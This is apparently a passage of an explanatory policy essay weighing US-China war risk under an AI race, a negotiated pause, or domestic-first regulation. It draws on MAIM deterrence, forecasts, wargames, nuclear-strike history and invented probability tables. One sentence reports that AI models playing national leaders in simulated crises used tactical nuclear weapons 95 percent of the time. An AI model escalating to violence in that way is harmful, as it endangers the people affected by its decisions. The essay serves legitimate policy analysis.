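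MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each would be destroyed in return. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate if attacked, but under MAIM it threatens to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. This is a form of preventive war, though its supporters hope nobody will have to fight it. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three proponents consider how the United States might respond if Beijing took the lead and argue that a country close to superintelligence would be a national security emergency for its rivals.

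This kind of deterrence appeals to a country that regulates at home first. Washington could slow its own companies without a treaty, confident that it could stop a Chinese sprint if one began. China could likewise stop an American sprint, so it would have less to fear from American research that it couldn't inspect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that such deterrence slows both sides, whereas in a race each side wants to slow only its rival.

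Barnett and Scher doubt that the arrangement would be stable. It requires governments to be able to see and interfere with each other's progress, so security must be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let a rival state in. Governments can see and interfere with frontier training fairly well while it needs many thousands of chips in one place. They could lose that ability if companies learned to train on less hardware or spread a training run over many sites. Better security at American companies would protect the American lead from theft, but it would also deprive China of its more covert ways to stop them.

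*Against racing to AGI* argues that AI could make surveillance and computer security so good that covert sabotage would stop working. Governments could then enforce Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) only by threatening to use missiles, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM present military strikes as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, but that doesn't help much if the milder options fail just as AI becomes most dangerous.

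There is also no agreed line between ordinary AI research and a bid for dominance. A government might act too late if it waited for clear evidence, or attack a project to build better chatbots if it acted on weak evidence. Mueller adds that it is hard to deter attackers with threats of punishment if they can conceal their role. That might encourage a government to sabotage a rival even when the rival was doing nothing unusual.

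Supporters can fairly reply that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, and that it is better for governments to discuss the limits beforehand. The United States and China could tell each other which activities they would regard as a bid for dominance, and keep AI projects away from cities. Zvi describes Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM, but under Plan A both governments would consent to the arrangement in advance and watch the same published records. Without such an agreement, the same threat depends on spying and on each side guessing what the other would tolerate.

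### Does restraint calm China?

The argument that domestic-first regulation could prevent war starts with China's current fears. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that other countries don't generally expect the United States to conquer them, but that superintelligence would open a vast gap between the country that had it and everyone else. He imagines Vladimir Putin, with a large nuclear arsenal, worrying that American AI might find a way to counter it "any month now". Chinese leaders could have the same worry. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, also expect AI that matches people at most cognitive work to intensify competition between states if it changes the distribution of power.

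The preventive-war example applies equally to China. If China would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war today, fighting is worth 15 points a year to it, or 300 over 20 years. If American superintelligence were about to reduce that chance to 5 percent, fighting later would be worth nothing, and the United States would have to give China 300 points this year to prevent an attack, but it has only 100. If American rules slowed the decline to one point a year, China could still expect 266 points from fighting next year, so 34 points would be enough, and American restraint would remove China's motive to attack without any promise from Beijing.

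On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev responded warmly, and in August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. This is an encouraging precedent for acting at home first, but negotiators had already been at work for years, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests. Chinese officials would find it much harder to confirm that American AI companies had slowed down.

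Whether domestic rules reassure China therefore depends on what they restrict. Rules that only delayed releases would give China no reason to feel safer, and tighter chip controls could cancel out any reassurance. Kokotajlo also thinks Chinese leaders probably still believe time is on their side. If so, the fear that American restraint is supposed to relieve may not be strong yet, although it could grow quickly once they saw they weren't catching up.

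If the United States stopped frontier AI training completely, the Chinese government would feel less threatened, but the US government would start to fear that China would overtake it. A partial slowdown is probably safer than either a halt or a race, because the United States can slow down a good deal without China overtaking it. Neither government would then face a sudden loss of power.

The law could also set in advance the conditions for loosening the limits. For example, it could raise the research share from 20 to 30 percent if government testers found that Chinese models were within three months of American ones. Beijing would know what to expect, and Washington could respond to a shrinking lead without scrapping its rules or resorting to sabotage. The testers would have to measure the gap much more accurately than anyone does now.

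## How likely is war on each path?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how likely a US-China war would be if the two governments signed a pause, or if the United States regulated at home first. The published estimates are for related events, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or a Chinese attack on American AI projects.

### What forecasters have estimated

The most regularly updated forecasts concern Taiwan. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) is a question on Metaculus, a public website that pools its users' forecasts. In November 2025, 886 forecasters put the chance of an invasion by 2028 at 10 percent. On a related question, 90 forecasters put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40 percent before 2030 and 70 percent before 2035.

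A 40 percent chance over about four years is roughly 12 percent a year. Improve the News' *Metaculus* quotes a similar Metaculus forecast, a 10 percent chance that China would attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026. None of these forecasts covers why China would act or whether American forces would fight, so they give no direct information about AI. But a pause or a domestic law might have to last a decade, and these forecasters think a Taiwan crisis in that time is more likely than not, whatever happens in AI.

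Forecasters can also estimate the risk of war under different policies. When Metaculus asked 19 people about an invasion of Taiwan, they put the chance at 10 percent if China disavowed force and 41 percent if it didn't. A government that disavows force probably wasn't planning to use it, so the gap doesn't show that a disavowal would prevent an invasion. Forecasts about an AI treaty would have the same problem. If the US and China were able to sign one, they would already be on better terms than they are now, so war would be less likely even if the treaty did nothing.

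The closest thing to an estimate of AI-related conflict comes from Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Delaney considers a United States that tries to build superintelligence alone, and estimates three things:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US succeeds | 70% |
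| If so, China's attacks set US AI back by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that Chinese attacks force a slowdown. The attacks could range from hacking to nuclear strikes, though Delaney thinks the milder ones are much more likely. The same figures give a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That case is the most likely to lead to war, but Delaney doesn't estimate how often it would. The 17 percent may be too high, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

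Delaney's chain describes a race, so it applies to either path only if that path fails. But it can be used to illustrate how much American restraint might reduce the risk. If domestic rules cut the chance that China feared losing its power from 70 to 35 percent, its 17 percent estimate would fall to about 8 percent.

Marsh ranks the AI Futures Project's plans by their overall risk of catastrophe but gives no odds of war. A deal with China ranks as much safer than a government-led race, with at most about half the risk that AI or a small group of people takes over. (The post's wording is "at least half as likely", but the surrounding argument makes sense only if this means "at most".) A race between private companies ranks last. For war alone, Marsh sees no clear difference between the two kinds of race. The ranking omits Kokotajlo's proposal to regulate first and then invite China, because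 the post predates it. Barnett and Scher's ratings of war risk omit it too.

Specialists in international security have mostly declined to estimate the probability of war. The RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues offers no joint prediction. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that would make an attack more likely. According to Import AI, a newsletter, leaders' belief in powerful AI is central. The two RAND researchers add that uncertainty about the danger could frighten leaders into acting or make them reluctant to take a great risk. Anyone estimating the probability of war on either path therefore has to start by guessing what Xi and an American president will believe about AI several years from now.

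### What players did in the exercises

RAND has run hundreds of simulations of crises over advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one simulation. The players acted as senior American officials advising the president. They learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks) within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted the government's help.

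Players responded to the same intelligence report differently depending on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive responses, including some that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. The exercise ended with advice to the president, so it couldn't show how China would have responded or whether anyone would have fought.

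In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, other players do respond. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Drawing on 43 games, its facilitators stress that races are destabilising and that international cooperation matters a great deal, but they haven't published separate rates of war for games with and without a treaty.

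The AI Futures Project's games come closest to testing a pause. The few that began with both governments wanting one went much better on average. In another game, China wanted a pause and the United States didn't. China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead, and conventional missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres. A pause that only the weaker side wants may be more dangerous than the cooperative games suggest, although this was a single game that started about nine months before superintelligence.

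Running many more games wouldn't necessarily produce a usable probability. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, discusses simulated crises in which AI models played the leaders. In one researcher's simulations, the models used tactical nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. In the article's own simulations, the models kept finding ways out of the crisis until the game's objectives changed. There were only a few runs of each version, but if the scoring rules can turn restraint into nuclear war, the number of wars across games partly reflects the rules.

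### How often governments have bombed nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar decision when a rival was building nuclear weapons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps later extended the list, and their *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) reports that only two attacks had come in peacetime by then, both by Israel. The others took place during wars or, in Iraq in the 1990s, during the long confrontation that followed one.

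Governments considered peacetime attacks much more often than they carried them out. These are the main cases up to 2012 in Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, leaving out Iran, whose case was still open:

| Target | Attacked in peacetime | Considered or proposed, then dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Had no nuclear weapons yet | Israel on Iraq (1981); Israel on Syria (2007) | US on China (early 1960s); Egypt on Israel (1967); Soviet Union on South Africa (1970s); India on Pakistan and Pakistan on India (1980s); South Korea and the US on North Korea (1990s) |
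| Had nuclear weapons | None | US on the Soviet Union (1950s); Soviet Union on China (1969); Libya on Israel (1981) |

Governments went ahead with an attack in two of the nine cases where the target didn't have the bomb, counting each pair of attacker and target once. Adding the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025 makes it four of 11, or about a third. The true share is probably lower, because plans that governments dropped are less likely to have become public.

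No government in the table went ahead with an attack on a nuclear-armed country in peacetime. That row is the one that resembles the United States and China, but it contains only three cases. If governments in that position attacked 20 percent of the time, there would still be a 51 percent chance of no attacks in three cases.

Some of the dropped plans were nearly carried out. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid would possibly, and perhaps probably, have led to war.

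Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no statistical evidence that fear of retaliation prevents attacks. States accepted severe consequences if they thought a particular rival would be dangerous with the bomb. In individual cases, though, the expected consequences clearly did matter, and Fuhrmann gives them as one reason the United States didn't bomb China or North Korea.

Attacks were more likely when the countries had a history of violent conflict and when the target was authoritarian. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes for the first time in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites a year later. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and China is authoritarian, so if the same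 pattern held, an American strike on China would be more likely than a Chinese strike on the United States.

The fighting spread much further in some cases than in others. Iraq did not strike back at Israel in 1981, nor did Syria in 2007, but Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and an American base in 2025. Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, calls the attacks on Iran a major gamble that nevertheless upended a dangerous status quo. During its 2026 war with the United States, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, as planners had anticipated for decades, but Lawfare reports that the United States had no workable plan for reopening the strait and that American allies balked at sending naval escorts.

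The record also matters for a negotiated pause, because inspections didn't always protect nuclear sites. Osirak was a civilian reactor under international safeguards when Israel destroyed it. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. An inspection agreement can therefore create new occasions for using force.

None of these rates applies directly to AI, though. Iraq and Syria each had one essential facility, whereas the United States and China have many data centres, and engineers can copy a model to a new site. An attacker could also hack or sabotage a data centre without bombing it. Lists of air raids leave out such operations, so they probably understate how often one side would take hostile action and overstate how often that would lead to war. People who expect superintelligence also think it could let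 a country dominate others, whereas a first nuclear bomb lets a country deter them. A leader who shared that expectation would have a stronger motive to attack than Kennedy had in 1963.

### Comparing the paths with invented numbers

Without real estimates, arithmetic can only show which disagreements matter. On each path, the route to war over ten years can be split into three steps. The first is a crisis, in which one government believes that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage in AI and considers acting. The second is violence, in which one side physically damages the other's AI sites or kills people. The third is open fighting between the two countries' armed forces. The chance of war is the chance of a crisis, multiplied by the chance that a crisis turns violent and the chance that the violence leads to open fighting.

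All the numbers below are invented. They cover only wars that start over AI.

| Situation | Crisis | Turns violent | Spreads | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race without limits | 50% | 30% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Pause that holds | 30% | 10% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Pause that collapses | 60% | 30% | 40% | 7.2% |
| Domestic rules and an invitation | 40% | 20% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Domestic rules and a threat of force | 60% | 35% | 40% | 8.4% |

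If a pause holds, the estimated risk of war is only 1.2 percent, because inspectors can resolve some suspicions. If it collapses, the risk is 7.2 percent, higher than in a race, because both countries have built up compute in the meantime. If a signed pause had a 25 percent chance of collapsing, its overall risk would be 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 7.2 = 2.7 percent, slightly lower than the 3.2 percent for domestic rules with an invitation.

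Small changes reverse that order:

| Change | Signed pause | Domestic rules and an invitation | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 3.2% | Pause |
| The pause has a 48% chance of collapsing | 4.1% | 3.2% | Domestic rules |
| Violence under a pause spreads 50% of the time | 3.4% | 3.2% | Domestic rules |
| Domestic rules cut the chance of a crisis to 30% | 2.7% | 2.4% | Domestic rules |
| The invitation has a 20% chance of becoming a threat of force | 2.7% | 4.2% | Pause |
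| Violence spreads only 20% of the time on every path | 1.4% | 1.6% | Pause |

The durability of the pause matters most. In this example, the pause is safer only if its chance of collapse is below one in three. Friedman reports that the 48 percent is the Plan A team's own estimate of the chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Counting every impaired deal as a collapse is pessimistic, since a treaty can lose some of its inspections and still keep the peace. But if two thirds of that 48 percent were full collapses, the two paths would be about equally dangerous.

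The war risk of regulating at home first depends on whether Washington only invites China to cooperate or ends up threatening force. If the chance that it threatens force is more than about 54 percent, regulating first is more likely to cause a war than racing.

The chance that violence spreads affects the ranking only if it differs between the paths. It might be lower under a treaty with a good hotline, or higher under one that authorises missile strikes on data centres.

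The comparison so far assumes that each attempt succeeds. Suppose instead that a serious American attempt at a treaty had a 20 percent chance of success and that Congress had a 40 percent chance of passing strong domestic rules. The 20 percent figure is the top of the range that Plan A estimates for its own plan. If either attempt failed, the race would continue, with its 6 percent risk of war.

| What Washington attempts | Calculation | Risk of war |
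|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 6.0% |
| A treaty only | 0.2 × 2.7 + 0.8 × 6.0 | 5.3% |
| Domestic rules and an invitation only | 0.4 × 3.2 + 0.6 × 6.0 | 4.9% |
| A treaty, then domestic rules if the talks fail | 0.2 × 2.7 + 0.8 × 4.9 | 4.4% |

A treaty would be safer than domestic regulation if it were reached, but it probably won't be, which makes it less useful to attempt. It would need about a 34 percent chance of success to do as well as domestic rules. Kokotajlo argues that China would be more likely to sign if the United States already had good rules. His argument is worth testing, because a higher chance of agreement would help the treaty more than most improvements to its text.

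Failed talks could also do harm, for instance by convincing each side that the other had been stalling. In this example, not negotiating would have been better only if failed talks raised the risk of the race from 6.0 to more than 6.8 percent.

Attempting both has the lowest war risk in the table, but that result assumes the chances of getting a treaty and of passing domestic rules are independent, which they probably aren't. A president who refuses to sign a pause is likely to veto domestic limits too, and an incident frightening enough to change one decision could change both. If Congress's chance of passing the rules fell to 10 percent after failed talks, attempting both would carry a war risk of about 5.1 percent, slightly higher than pursuing domestic rules from the start.
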